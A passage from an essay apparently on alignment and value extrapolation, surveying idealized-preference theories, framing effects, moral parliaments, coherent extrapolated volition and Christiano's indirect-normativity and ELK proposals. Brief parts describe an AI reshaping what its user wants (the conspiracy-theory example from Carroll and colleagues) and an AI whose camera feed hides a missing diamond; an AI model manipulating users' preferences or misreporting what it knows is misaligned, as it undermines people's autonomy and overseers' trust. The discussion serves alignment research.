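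Norlin finds the argument about personality suggestive but not conclusive, because Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require all the information there is. A theory could instead require everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Other philosophers had already required less than full information. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that they imagine the options accurately.

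These limited versions escape the charge of incoherence, since an ordinary person can meet them, but they are less likely to yield a single verdict. If a person can take in only some of the relevant books and experiences, someone has to select them, and different selections may give different verdicts. What a person can know also depends on what they have already lived through. After twenty years of stubborn insensitivity, someone may no longer be able to learn what sympathy is like. Loeb saw a related problem with tying the standard to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for them would then depend on what other people happened to have discovered.

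Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts that Sobel and Rosati refute the theory as Railton stated it, but makes a different argument. On Railton's account, a person's good is whatever the procedure delivers and can't be checked directly, so the procedure has to deliver something definite. Suppose a fully informed version of someone goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants their actual self to convert too. An equally well-informed version might not have converted, and neither version would have missed a fact or reasoned badly.

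As a remedy, Shemmer considers counting the informed self's advice only when the actual person, or somebody they have good reason to trust, could see a justification for it. This rules out the convert's advice, but also much of what people wanted from idealization. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and come to prefer it. Tasting vanilla caused the preference but gave no reason that connects with anything the actual person already wants, so the recommendation doesn't count. Shemmer concludes that a theory repaired in this way no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by someone's good. Blocking every change of taste that the facts don't force makes the answer more definite, but at the expense of preventing people from discovering new things to like.

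### What the facts leave open

Suppose all these objections fail and someone could know everything. Carlsmith calls such a version of himself "galaxy Joe" because he thinks it would need a brain the size of a galaxy. Two galaxy Joes could each have read every book and had every experience, but in different orders. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that they would value the same things.

His reason comes from David Hume's view that people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If a little knowledge of the world can't settle what someone should ultimately care about, complete knowledge can't either. Galaxy Joe still has to decide how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with an elegant principle. One suggestion is to use whatever methods work in subjects with checkable answers, such as preferring simple theories in ethics if they do well in physics.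 But simplicity is useful in physics because it helps people get the answers right, and that reason doesn't apply where there is no right answer apart from whatever the method produces.

Perhaps a person's present attitudes could choose the method of reflection. They may already endorse some way of thinking things through, and their verdict would be whatever they reached by following it properly. Carlsmith replies that most people have no such plan. He imagines Bob, who has to design a procedure for working out his own values. Bob's design may depend on the weather, his breakfast, or which books he has read and in what order. If someone asks him which of the possible designs best represents him, his answer may also depend on his breakfast. Letting present attitudes choose the method also makes them infallible about that choice, which matters most. Some people would choose a procedure that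 fixed their current beliefs in place before they had learned much. An observer naturally wants to say that they wouldn't choose it if they knew better, but that appeals to an idealized version of them, which the procedure was supposed to define.

The remaining possibility is to accept a procedure if the person who comes out of it approves of it. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass, because people will usually be glad of whatever led to the values they now have. People who have spent time in a machine that produces bliss might come to regard bliss as the highest good, and they would describe their time in the machine as when they understood this. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing.

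Approval afterwards is only weak evidence that a procedure gave someone insight. If 95 per cent of people would approve after gaining insight, and 90 per cent would approve after merely being reshaped, then approval multiplies the odds of insight by a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. Regret is stronger evidence. On the same figures, 5 per cent of those who gained insight would regret the procedure, compared with 10 per cent of those it reshaped, so regret halves the odds. The test can provide evidence against some procedures, but a great many will pass it, and they will lead to different verdicts.

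Adding more checking does not help either. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as what he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have found a mistake in the shorter one.

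Carlsmith allows that different routes might still converge, and he doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. Even if none of these selves has special authority, they may agree on enough to be useful, which is the hope behind proposals to let them vote as a parliament. He concludes that where they disagree, a person can't discover which one to obey and has to choose. A person who learns what they would come to value then has one more fact to respond to. If they learn that they would become a villain under conditions they thought ideal, they are free to reject the villain's values.

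This view is narrower than the claim that anything goes. "If you read these books in this order, you would say yes" can still be true or false, and an answerer could report it. But the answerer could not infer "you would say yes" from several such statements.

### Better off as judged by which self

Economists and lawyers have had a version of this argument about policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and firms should arrange choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". That phrase is meant to keep the planner's own values out of the decision. In the standard example, a cafeteria puts fruit at the front of the counter. The customers' own judgement can guide that decision only if the arrangement of the counter doesn't affect it.

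The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have a true preference behind their choices. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in 2016 that behavioural economists often picture an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychology. Suppose a customer wants cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. The usual diagnosis is that one of the layouts obscures his true preference. But he may know all about the calories and prices, reason about them perfectly, and still find that the sight of the cake makes him want it. Logic does not require a desire to stay the same when the surroundings change. If he has made no error, there is no corrected preference for a planner to recover.

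Sunstein conceded part of this in a 2018 comment on Sugden's work. Some people, he wrote, have clear preferences beforehand, such as a driver who wants the quickest route, and some acknowledge a problem of self-control. Others would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or have later preferences that are themselves a product of the nudge. He agreed that for this last group, the criterion of making people better off as judged by themselves doesn't pick out a unique answer. Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a pension at 6 per cent of salary, and they come to think of 6 per cent as sensible. If it had enrolled them at 10 per cent, they might now think that was sensible instead. Either scheme makes them better off as judged by themselves, so their satisfaction doesn't help the employer choose between the two.

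Sunstein thought that most cases were not like this. Sugden is more sceptical, partly because someone who says they ought to eat less cake is not admitting that each slice was a failure of self-control. For the hard cases, Sunstein suggested looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Both suggestions have problems as definitions of a person's good. A direct measure of welfare needs a standard other than the person's own judgement. And the way people are informed before they choose can shape their later judgement, just as the default pension did.

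### When order can reverse a conclusion

So far the argument has relied on examples. The political theorist Christian List proved a theorem in 2004 that gives exact conditions under which order can reverse a conclusion, and Gold and List applied it to framing effects in one person's decisions. In their model, a person has an initial disposition towards each of a set of propositions, which is whether they would accept it if they considered it entirely by itself. Write δ(φ) = 1 if they would accept proposition φ, and δ(φ) = 0 if not. A decision path is the order in which they take the propositions up. As they go along they follow the modus ponens rule:

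- If the propositions they have accepted so far entail φ, they accept φ. If those propositions entail not-φ, they accept not-φ. Their initial disposition makes no difference in either case.
- If the propositions they have accepted so far entail neither, they follow their disposition, and accept φ only if δ(φ) = 1.

Suppose Nadia is disposed to accept three things: she promised to lend her brother the car; if she promised, she ought to lend it; and she ought not to lend it, because he drives badly. If she starts with the promise and the idea that promising obliges her to lend the car, she has to conclude that she ought to lend it, and she overrules her worry about his driving. If she starts with the worry and then recalls the promise, she has to reject that idea. She has the same dispositions and follows the same rule both times.

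Nadia's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about lending the car, meaning that one consistent set of propositions she is disposed to accept entails that she should lend it, while another consistent set entails that she should not. A conclusion φ is path dependent if one path leads to φ and another to not-φ. List proves that this happens under the modus ponens rule if and only if the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about φ.

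The proof starts with a person who is disposed to accept every proposition in a consistent set that entails φ. They can consider those propositions first. Nothing they have already accepted will contradict any of them, so they accept them all and must then accept φ. If another such set entails not-φ, starting with that set leads them to not-φ. Conversely, a person accepts φ on a path only if they were disposed to accept it or propositions they accepted earlier entail it, and those propositions also trace back to their dispositions. So if one path leads to φ and another to not-φ, each conclusion is entailed by a consistent set of propositions the person is disposed to accept.

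Gold and List use this to analyse a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and there are two possible programmes. The sure programme saves exactly 200 people. The gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Tversky and Kahneman described the results to one group as lives saved, and 72 per cent chose the sure programme. They described the same results to another group as deaths, with 400 people dying under the sure programme, and 78 per cent chose the gamble.

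Gold and List suppose that a person is disposed to accept the facts and principles in steps 1 to 3 of both columns below, but is not disposed in advance to accept either conclusion in step 4. The wording leads the person to start in one column or the other.

| Step | Wording in terms of lives saved | Wording in terms of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sure programme is certain to save some people. | The sure programme is certain to leave some people to die. |
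| 2 | The gamble may save nobody. | The gamble may let everybody live. |
| 3 | It is better to save some people for certain than to risk saving nobody. | It is better to have a chance that nobody dies than to leave some people to die for certain. |
| 4 | So the sure programme is better. | So the gamble is better. |

The facts in both columns are true of the same two programmes, and many people find both principles in step 3 attractive. No proposition in the table before step 4 directly contradicts another. The conflict appears only when someone puts the facts and principles together, so people can fail to notice it. Searching for such conflicts is laborious, because a person with twenty relevant opinions would have more than a million combinations to check.

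People in the experiment presumably stopped once they had an answer, but under the modus ponens rule, going on to the other column would not have changed it. Someone who has concluded that the sure programme is better goes on to accept that it leaves some people to die and that the gamble may let everybody live. When they reach the principle about leaving people to die, it contradicts what they have already accepted, so they reject it. Complete information doesn't remove the order effect either. If they learn all four facts before considering either principle, they still accept whichever principle they consider first and reject the other.

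The theorem shows only that opposite paths exist. A framing effect also requires the two presentations to lead people down opposite paths, which Gold and List treat as a separate, empirical condition. They have some evidence for this in the case of the bets. In a 1989 study by David Schkade and Eric Johnson, people whose preferences reversed spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. For the disease problem, Gold and List suggest that talk of saving lives brings the propositions about saving to mind first. That is plausible, but Kahneman and Tversky had a different explanation, prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when an outcome looks like a gain and seek it when the outcome looks like a loss. If that is the whole explanation, the effect could occur without anyone considering any principles.

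The two wordings went to different groups, so no participant visibly contradicted themselves. But 72 per cent chose the sure programme under the first wording and 22 per cent under the second. If the groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

The model includes some paths that hardly anyone would take. If Nadia begins with her worry about the driving and the principle that promises oblige her, the rule requires her to conclude that she never made the promise. Gold and List accept that some logically possible paths may be psychologically impossible, but they leave open the possibility that people sometimes revise their view of the facts to suit their principles. An informer can exploit only the paths that a real presentation can lead a person to take.

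### An error with more than one correction

Someone who believes in a single verdict can welcome the theorem. In this model, reordering can turn a person's "yes" into a "no" only if their opinions already conflict, which everyone would consider a fault. Order effects would then be signs of that fault, just as getting two different totals from one column of figures is a sign of a mistake in the addition. The person should find and remove the conflict, after which the order will no longer matter.

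The difficulty is that an inconsistency can be removed in more than one way. Nadia can restore consistency by deciding that she was wrong about the driving, or that this promise doesn't bind her. She could also give up the belief that she made the promise, though that would mean denying a plain fact. In the disease problem the facts are fixed, but a person can keep the principle about saving some people for certain and drop the one about leaving people to die, or do the reverse, or drop both. Logic requires giving something up but doesn't determine what. A wrong total in a column of figures is different, because the figures determine the right total.

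The preference for whatever came first comes from the modus ponens rule. Gold and List mention an alternative, the modus tollens rule, under which a person keeps their disposition towards the new proposition and revises what they accepted earlier. If they give up the earlier principle rather than a fact, they keep the principle they met last. Both rules leave the person consistent, but with different opinions, much as tie-breaking led some of Freivogel's simulated agents to different equilibria.

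A defender of the single verdict might say that dropping both principles is plainly the best repair of the disease problem, because each programme saves 200 people on average and anyone who thinks clearly will see that the programmes are equally good. Some people may well conclude this, but the argument assumes that only the expected number of survivors matters. A person who cares about avoiding the worst outcome may reject that principle on reflection. Whether they accept it could depend on what they have already accepted when they consider it.

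People's reactions when someone points out the conflict are some evidence about this. Tversky and Kahneman thought that most people would want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but "are often uncertain how to resolve detected inconsistencies", in a passage that Gold and List quote. Gold and List also cite a 1995 study by Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues in which some people kept their reversed preferences after the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency. The wish for consistency supports the idea that order effects are errors. One would expect the uncertainty about how to achieve it if nothing in the person's existing opinions determined the correction, but also if something did and they hadn't yet found it, so the evidence doesn't decide between the two views.

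The theorem also can't support the stronger claim that path dependence always comes from inconsistency, because it assumes that a person's initial dispositions are fixed. Velleman's photographs, Rosati's contrasting lives and the novel that turns altruists into egoists all affect verdicts by changing those dispositions. A reader's opinions could be consistent both when she was an altruist before reading that novel and when she was an egoist afterward, and her verdict would still depend on whether she had read it.

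## The verdict as what many paths share

A reader who becomes an egoist after one novel, and would have stayed an altruist without it, has two possible verdicts and no rule for choosing between them. One response is to stop looking for the right briefing and consider all the acceptable ones together. Instead of V(p, b, q) for one particular b, take the set

S(p, q) = { V(p, b, q) : b in B },

which contains every verdict that some acceptable briefing would produce. If the set has only one member, the person has a single reflective verdict. If it has several, an answerer should assert only what holds on all of them.

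Suppose Ines asks whether she should give a kidney to a stranger, and there are ten acceptable briefings, all true. Some open with the people on the waiting list and others with the operation. Seven would lead her to conclude that she should donate, and the other three that she shouldn't. All ten would also lead her to conclude that she should tell her husband before signing anything. An answerer who relies only on the conclusions common to all ten can tell her to talk to her husband, but not whether to donate.

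### What no briefing would overturn

Economists have worked out a strict version of this idea for ordinary choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted to use only people's choices to judge what makes them better off, even when those choices conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the "ancillary condition", meaning anything else that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count as part of the options. Examples are the time of the choice, the way the information is presented, and which option is the default. A feature belongs to the option if it would stay the same when somebody else chose on the person's behalf, as a car's colour would. Otherwise it belongs to the ancillary condition, as the moment at which the person chooses does.

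They then define a relation P* between options:

x P* y if and only if, in every situation where x and y are both available, the person does not choose y.

In Ines's case, verdicts take the place of choices, and briefings take the place of ancillary conditions. Donating ranks above refusing under P* only if no acceptable briefing leads her to refuse. Three acceptable briefings do, so P* does not rank the two options.

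The main property of P* is that it has no cycles. Suppose it had one, with each option ranked above the next and the last ranked above the first. A person offered all of these options at once would have to choose one, but each has another ranked above it, and the person never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available. So there can be no cycle, and a planner who follows P* can't end up like Francene, endlessly paying to swap one city for another. The proof assumes that the person always chooses something, which for reflective verdicts means that every briefing in B has to bring the person to a settled opinion.

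P* can still leave some pairs of options unranked. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes someone who picks onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Suppose that this person takes onions when all three are on offer. They never choose pineapple when they could have onions, or mushrooms when they could have pineapple, so P* ranks onions above pineapple and pineapple above mushrooms. But it leaves onions and mushrooms unranked, because the person takes onions when all three are on offer and mushrooms when those are the only two. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps in order to respect every choice. They also prove that any relation that fills a gap implies that one of the person's choices was a mistake. If the relation ranks x above y where P* does not, then in some situation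 the person chose y although x was available.

### Letting the versions vote

A person facing a deadline may want an answer even when the paths disagree. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest combining the conflicting verdicts, using an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. An AI would simulate many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions would then form a parliament, vote on the person's choices and trade votes with one another.

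If each of Ines's ten briefings supplies one member, a simple vote goes seven to three for donating a kidney. Trading votes could reverse that result if the three who refuse care far more about the matter than the other seven do, perhaps because Ines's daughter might need a kidney one day. The three could offer their votes on how much Ines gives to charity in return for votes against donating. The same ten verdicts can therefore produce either answer, depending on how strongly the members feel and what the rules allow them to trade.

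The parliament avoids three of Sobel's objections to a fully informed adviser. It has a method for combining conflicting voices, and because no single adviser has to live every life, it doesn't need the amnesia model, with its distorted rankings and the risk of driving the adviser mad. His remaining objection still applies. A version of Ines who has known a far better life might see her present one as people see life after a severe brain injury, and advise that she would be better off dead. That advice would reflect the contrast between the two lives, even though her actual life may be well worth living. A parliament of such versions could vote for that advice by a large majority.

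Muehlhauser and Williamson mention other difficulties with the parliament. No member has lived all the possible lives, so each may misjudge the ones they haven't lived. If most paths would drive a person insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". They think such problems may be tolerable because the parliament is a way to find out what is good for someone, not a definition of it.

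Trading also gives power to members willing to do harm. According to a note Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023, Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in Bostrom's original design, in which each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of members would create a hell 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1, the other members' expected value if talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to hand over everything in exchange for being left alone, which would be worth 0. Yudkowsky was writing about a parliament of different people, but one of a person's own extrapolated versions could also come to hate what the others love.

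Majority voting on several questions can produce contradictions. Suppose seven of the ten versions think that Ines should donate, and seven think that if she donates she must give up her job as a removal worker. As few as four may hold both opinions, so the other six can think that she should keep the job. An answerer who reports the majority view on each question would tell Ines that she should donate, that she must give up her job if she does, and that she should keep it. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, because if every version accepts two premises and reasons consistently, every version accepts what follows from them.

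### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only where the extrapolations agree, and he named spread and muddle as two ways they can fail to agree. Spread is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. Someone's wish is spread if they have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would be dissatisfied with or without a banana. Ines's ten briefings show spread. Her wishes would be muddled if she would regret having the operation and would also regret refusing it. More information about which briefing she will read could reduce the spread but not the muddle.

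Yudkowsky also considered distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. All three weaken the case for acting, but less quickly when the action would only prevent something. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If spread and muddle become too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. For Ines, such an AI would not book the operation, but it might warn her against anything that would make her ineligible to donate later.

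Yudkowsky's idea of agreement takes into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, so a weak and muddled preference in 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one in 10 per cent. He was unsure about these rules, and says later in the same document that they may not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

The Arbital page recommends that the AI ignore whatever the extrapolations disagree about. If they agree that people should not be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on toppings. Disagreement about everything would suggest that the programmers had chosen a silly method of extrapolation. This reply assumes that a sensible method would find substantial agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume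 that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point, and aims instead to serve many people pursuing different goals.

### The price of a violin

Averaging seems to use all the verdicts without favouring any one of them. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, tests this on a simple case. An AI asks someone, at different times and in different words, what they would hypothetically pay for a small violin. The prices vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5, but they vary systematically. They depend on whether the AI asks in the morning, around midday or in the evening, and on whether it describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade".

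Once the AI has noticed the pattern, 5.5 is only one of several reasonable answers. The evening prices are higher but fewer, so giving them extra weight would raise the average slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight morning prices average 5 and two evening prices average 7.5. The plain mean is 5.5, but if morning and evening count equally it is 6.25. The AI might instead conclude that the person is most themselves in the evening and ignore the other prices. It would also have to decide whether the higher price for a handmade violin reflects a real love of craftsmanship or a brief reaction to a pleasant word. Armstrong thinks that the person's preferences about their own preferences are highly relevant to these decisions. They may help, but the person's opinion of their evening self could also depend on the time of day.

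The prices are also hard to collect. Armstrong expects that an AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the later answers. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, which sets out the method behind the example, therefore imagines each question as the first one asked in a given period, perhaps a week, so that the AI records the person's values without reshaping them. The post predicts that the answers will contradict each other, but in informative ways. A commenter on the violin example asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since people usually expect their opinions to improve the longer they think.

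The commenter has a point about reflective verdicts, because a briefing is meant to change the person's first reaction. But in practice Ines can still read only one of her ten briefings without having read any of the others. An answerer has to use a model of her to predict what she would conclude after reading each of the other nine alone, and nobody can check those predictions by asking her.

### Counting the same briefing twice

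Suppose someone makes ten near-copies of one of the three briefings that lead Ines to refuse, changing a few unimportant words in each. Each copy is acceptable and also leads her to refuse. Only 7 of the 20 briefings now lead her to donate, although the copies contain no new fact or argument. The table compares this with two other changes to the original ten.

| Acceptable briefings | Share ending in "donate" | Majority verdict on donating | Unanimous verdict on donating | Unanimous verdict on telling her husband |
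|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 70% | Yes | None | Yes |
| Ten near-copies of one "refuse" briefing added | 35% | No | None | Yes |
| The three "refuse" briefings removed | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One briefing added that ends in "donate, and don't tell him" | 73% | Yes | None | None |

Near-copies of a briefing change the average and can reverse the vote, but they don't affect what all the briefings share. One truly different briefing can remove something from this unanimous core, so an informer who wants the answerer to stay silent needs to get only one dissenting briefing accepted.

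Voting theorists have studied the problem of duplicate candidates since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition called independence of clones. A voting rule satisfies it if adding a duplicate of one candidate doesn't change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a standard method for training language models on people's comparisons of answers fails a similar test, because near-duplicate answers can significantly change what the training rewards. The paper's remedy gives an answer less weight the more it resembles others.

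The same remedy would work for the ten copies of Ines's briefing if similar wording always led to similar verdicts. Procaccia and colleagues assume this about answers, and their example of a near-copy is a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Framing effects violate the assumption. Two descriptions of the violin may differ only in the word "handmade" and still lead to different prices, so a rule that treated them as copies would ignore the difference that changed the price.

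In a parliament, the effect of copies depends on the voting rule. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent with 60 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting a runaway trolley, and 40 per cent in deontology, which forbids it. Each theory has a budget equal to its share of confidence, and casting v votes uses v² of that budget. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6, or about 0.77 votes, and deontology √0.4, or about 0.63, so diverting wins with 55 per cent of the votes. If deontology is split into two variants that agree about the trolley, with 20 per cent confidence in each, each variant can cast about 0.45 votes, and their combined 0.89 votes defeat diverting. The paper adopts a different rule, under which such a split makes no difference as long as the variants have the same preferences as the original theory.

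Giving every briefing equal weight still requires a decision about what to count. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, and ten items in 3,628,800. If each order counts once, a selection of ten items has about 30,000 times the influence of a selection of five, just because it is longer. Counting each selection once would remove that imbalance, but someone would have to decide that selections are the right thing to count.

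### When the core is empty

Requiring every briefing to support a conclusion removes the need to weight them, but it may leave an answerer with very little to say. Suppose each briefing has an independent 1 per cent chance of leading Ines to an eccentric conclusion. The chance that none of them does is about 90 per cent with ten briefings, but less than 1 per cent with 500. The answerer could instead assert whatever 95 per cent of the briefings support. But working out that percentage requires weights, so near-copies of a briefing would again affect the result.

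*Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler 2008) shows how badly this can affect policy. It discusses people who demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. If someone would pay at most £10 for a cleaner river but want at least £30 to let it become dirty again, then at any price in between, their choices don't settle whether the clean river is worth the money. With enough disagreement of this kind, a government that learns of a small new source of pollution may have no grounds for responding. The published version (Mandler 2014) finds that even a small diversity of preferences across frames can make every way of distributing goods count as optimal.

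The same difficulty arises for an AI that can change what its user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call such an AI's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every version of the user that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he were to stop believing. Only doing nothing passes the test. This seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same ratings. Those ratings might also fit a reluctant pupil who will later be glad of the lessons, and the test would forbid the lessons.

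Doing nothing is not always neutral. An answerer who stays silent makes Ines more likely to go ahead with the operation if she already has a date for it, and less likely if she hasn't yet signed up. This hardly matters on a trivial question, but people tend to seek advice about things like kidneys and children because they see strong reasons on both sides, and different briefings are most likely to lead to different verdicts on those questions.

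Even when the core is empty, the answerer can truthfully tell Ines that her verdict depends on which considerations she meets first, and that when she refuses, it is usually because of thoughts of her daughter. She may find this more useful than a "yes". But it is also new information, and reading it could change what she concludes.

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argue that unanimity is uninformative for a wide range of policy problems, and recommend weights. In their model, one frame reveals what the person should choose, but the planner doesn't know which. The planner can then score each option by

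W(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ),

where u(x, θ) is how good option x is according to the person's choices in frame θ, and ψ(θ) is the weight on that frame. Choices alone can't supply the weights, any more than they can show how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

A planner who can't settle on one set of weights can judge each option by the worst score it gets under any plausible set. Suppose that donating scores +1 on the briefings that favour it and −1 on the others, and refusing scores 0 on all of them. If the favourable briefings get 70 per cent of the weight, donating scores 0.4 and ranks above refusing. If the planner thinks any weight from 40 to 80 per cent is plausible, donating's worst score is −0.2, so it ranks below refusing.

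Naik and Reck treat the weights as reflecting uncertainty about which frame is right, so their approach is a cautious form of the view that there is one verdict. Someone who thinks no frame is the right one can use the same formula, but can't defend the weights as estimates of anything.

The unanimous core also depends on which briefings we accept. Bernheim and Rangel recommend leaving out situations in which people misunderstand their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. By the same reasoning, a briefing that leads Ines to misread the risk of surgery should not count. But the rule doesn't exclude a briefing that she understands perfectly and that still leads her to refuse.

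A mistake that all the briefings share is harder to detect. Naik and Reck discuss an objection from Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues, who point out that someone may always choose one option over another because they never notice the second. Their choices would all agree but still misrepresent what they prefer. If none of Ines's briefings mentions that a donor can direct a kidney to a relative of their choice, a briefing that does mention it may lead to a different verdict.

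Ines could be asked to choose the briefings herself. Bernheim and Rangel consider this kind of choice between choices and find that it only adds another situation to the list, with its own timing and wording. If it counts alongside the others, P* ranks no more options than before, and possibly fewer. If it overrules them, someone has to justify giving it that authority, and asking Ines to confirm it would require yet another choice.

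## The verdict as the result of a procedure fixed in advance

If Ines has to confirm her choice of briefings, and then confirm the confirmation, the questions never end unless a rule sets a stopping point. Courts have such rules. A jury hears the prosecution first, considers only the evidence that the judge admits, and deliberates until it agrees or the judge dismisses it. The jury might have decided differently with other witnesses or another order of speeches, but we still accept its decision as the verdict, because a verdict is whatever a jury decides in a properly run trial.

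Reflective verdicts could work the same way. If the stipulated procedure picks out a single briefing b*, then "what p would conclude about q" means V(p, b*, q). Other careful briefings might have led p to other conclusions, but those conclusions are not p's verdict under this definition.

A distinction Rawls drew in 1971 shows how much this requires of a procedure. Whether a defendant committed the crime does not depend on the trial, so even a faultless trial can convict an innocent person. But if gamblers join freely and the bets are fair, any resulting distribution of the money is fair, because there is no other standard for it to meet. A procedure for deciding whether a glass holds bleach is like the trial, but one for deciding about Ines's kidney may have to be like the fair game, and its result would then be right only because the procedure produced it.

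### One person in a simulated room

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write such a procedure down exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it what is valuable. The design has four steps:

1. Record in detail what one person sees and hears and how they respond. The simplest model that fits the record stands for the person.
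2. Place the modelled person in a simulated setting with a computer to help them, and let them think for a very long time.
3. Read whatever they finally enter at the computer as a measure of how good an outcome is.
4. Have the AI act so as to make that measure as high as it can.

This program would take far too long to run, so the AI has to estimate its output, much as a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Christiano presented the design as the first precise goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", but he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

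The setting also offers some protection against steering. If the simulated room takes no input from the AI, the AI can't give the person a persuasive book. But a person with an enormous computer might decide to simulate the AI and ask its advice, which would allow it to influence them again. Isolation also has a drawback, since someone who has spent a very long time in a simulated room may come to think in ways that no actual person would recognise.

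*Implementing our considered judgment* replaces the ages with a few days. A person receives a question and may reason, run experiments or ring a friend before writing an answer. They may also put any other question to an oracle, J, which immediately returns what they would have written if they had spent the same few days on that question instead. Let R[Q, J] be the answer they write to question Q with J's help. Then J gives the person's considered judgement if

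J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q.

This can let a person of modest ability answer very hard questions. To decide whether White can win from a chess position, for example, the person lists White's moves and consults J about the position after each one. Each of those answers depends on J's answers about the positions one move later, and so on until checkmate, which anyone can recognise.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may answer at random, but there may be more than one. Suppose Ines decides whether to donate by asking the oracle whether she would be ashamed to refuse, and decides whether she would be ashamed by asking whether she ought to donate. Answering "yes" to both questions satisfies the equation, and so does answering "no" to both. The essay describes the same problem in chess, where a player who overlooks that positions can repeat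 may give the loop any value. A solution may also fail to provide a verdict. If a contrary person always writes the opposite of what the oracle tells them, the only solution is an oracle that says "yes" half the time.

A procedure can fix the person, the surroundings and the time allowed and still permit more than one answer. The rules must also choose among the solutions, or permit only chains of questions that end. The essay suggests falling back on such chains if close scrutiny cannot detect a worse kind of solution, a virus-like answer that leads whoever reads it to give that same answer to every question.

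### Handing over a day at a time

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set the procedure in ordinary life instead of a simulated room. Their main subject is how to make an AI report what it knows, for example that a diamond is gone from its vault although the camera still shows it. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved and consider how a person could then direct an AI whose plans are far beyond that person's understanding. The person judges only the next day or so and leaves later judgments to the person they will have become by then.

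Each action the AI could take leads to a different tomorrow, with a slightly different version of the person in it. The person asks factual questions about these versions, such as whether each had enough to eat, and picks the one, H₁, whose decisions they would trust most. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, which gives H₂, and continues through a long series to a final delegate, H-limit. It then takes the action it predicts H-limit would like best. People will usually pick a near-future self, but they can pick someone else if they are about to die or think another person is wiser.

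Ines only has to say today whether she would trust her own judgment more after a Tuesday spent talking to a surgeon or after one spent fending off a campaigner's phone calls. She doesn't yet have to say whether she should donate a kidney. After many such days, she will have a view about that. The AI doesn't have to predict her view in any detail, because its main task is to keep her safe and preserve her options until she has worked out what she wants.

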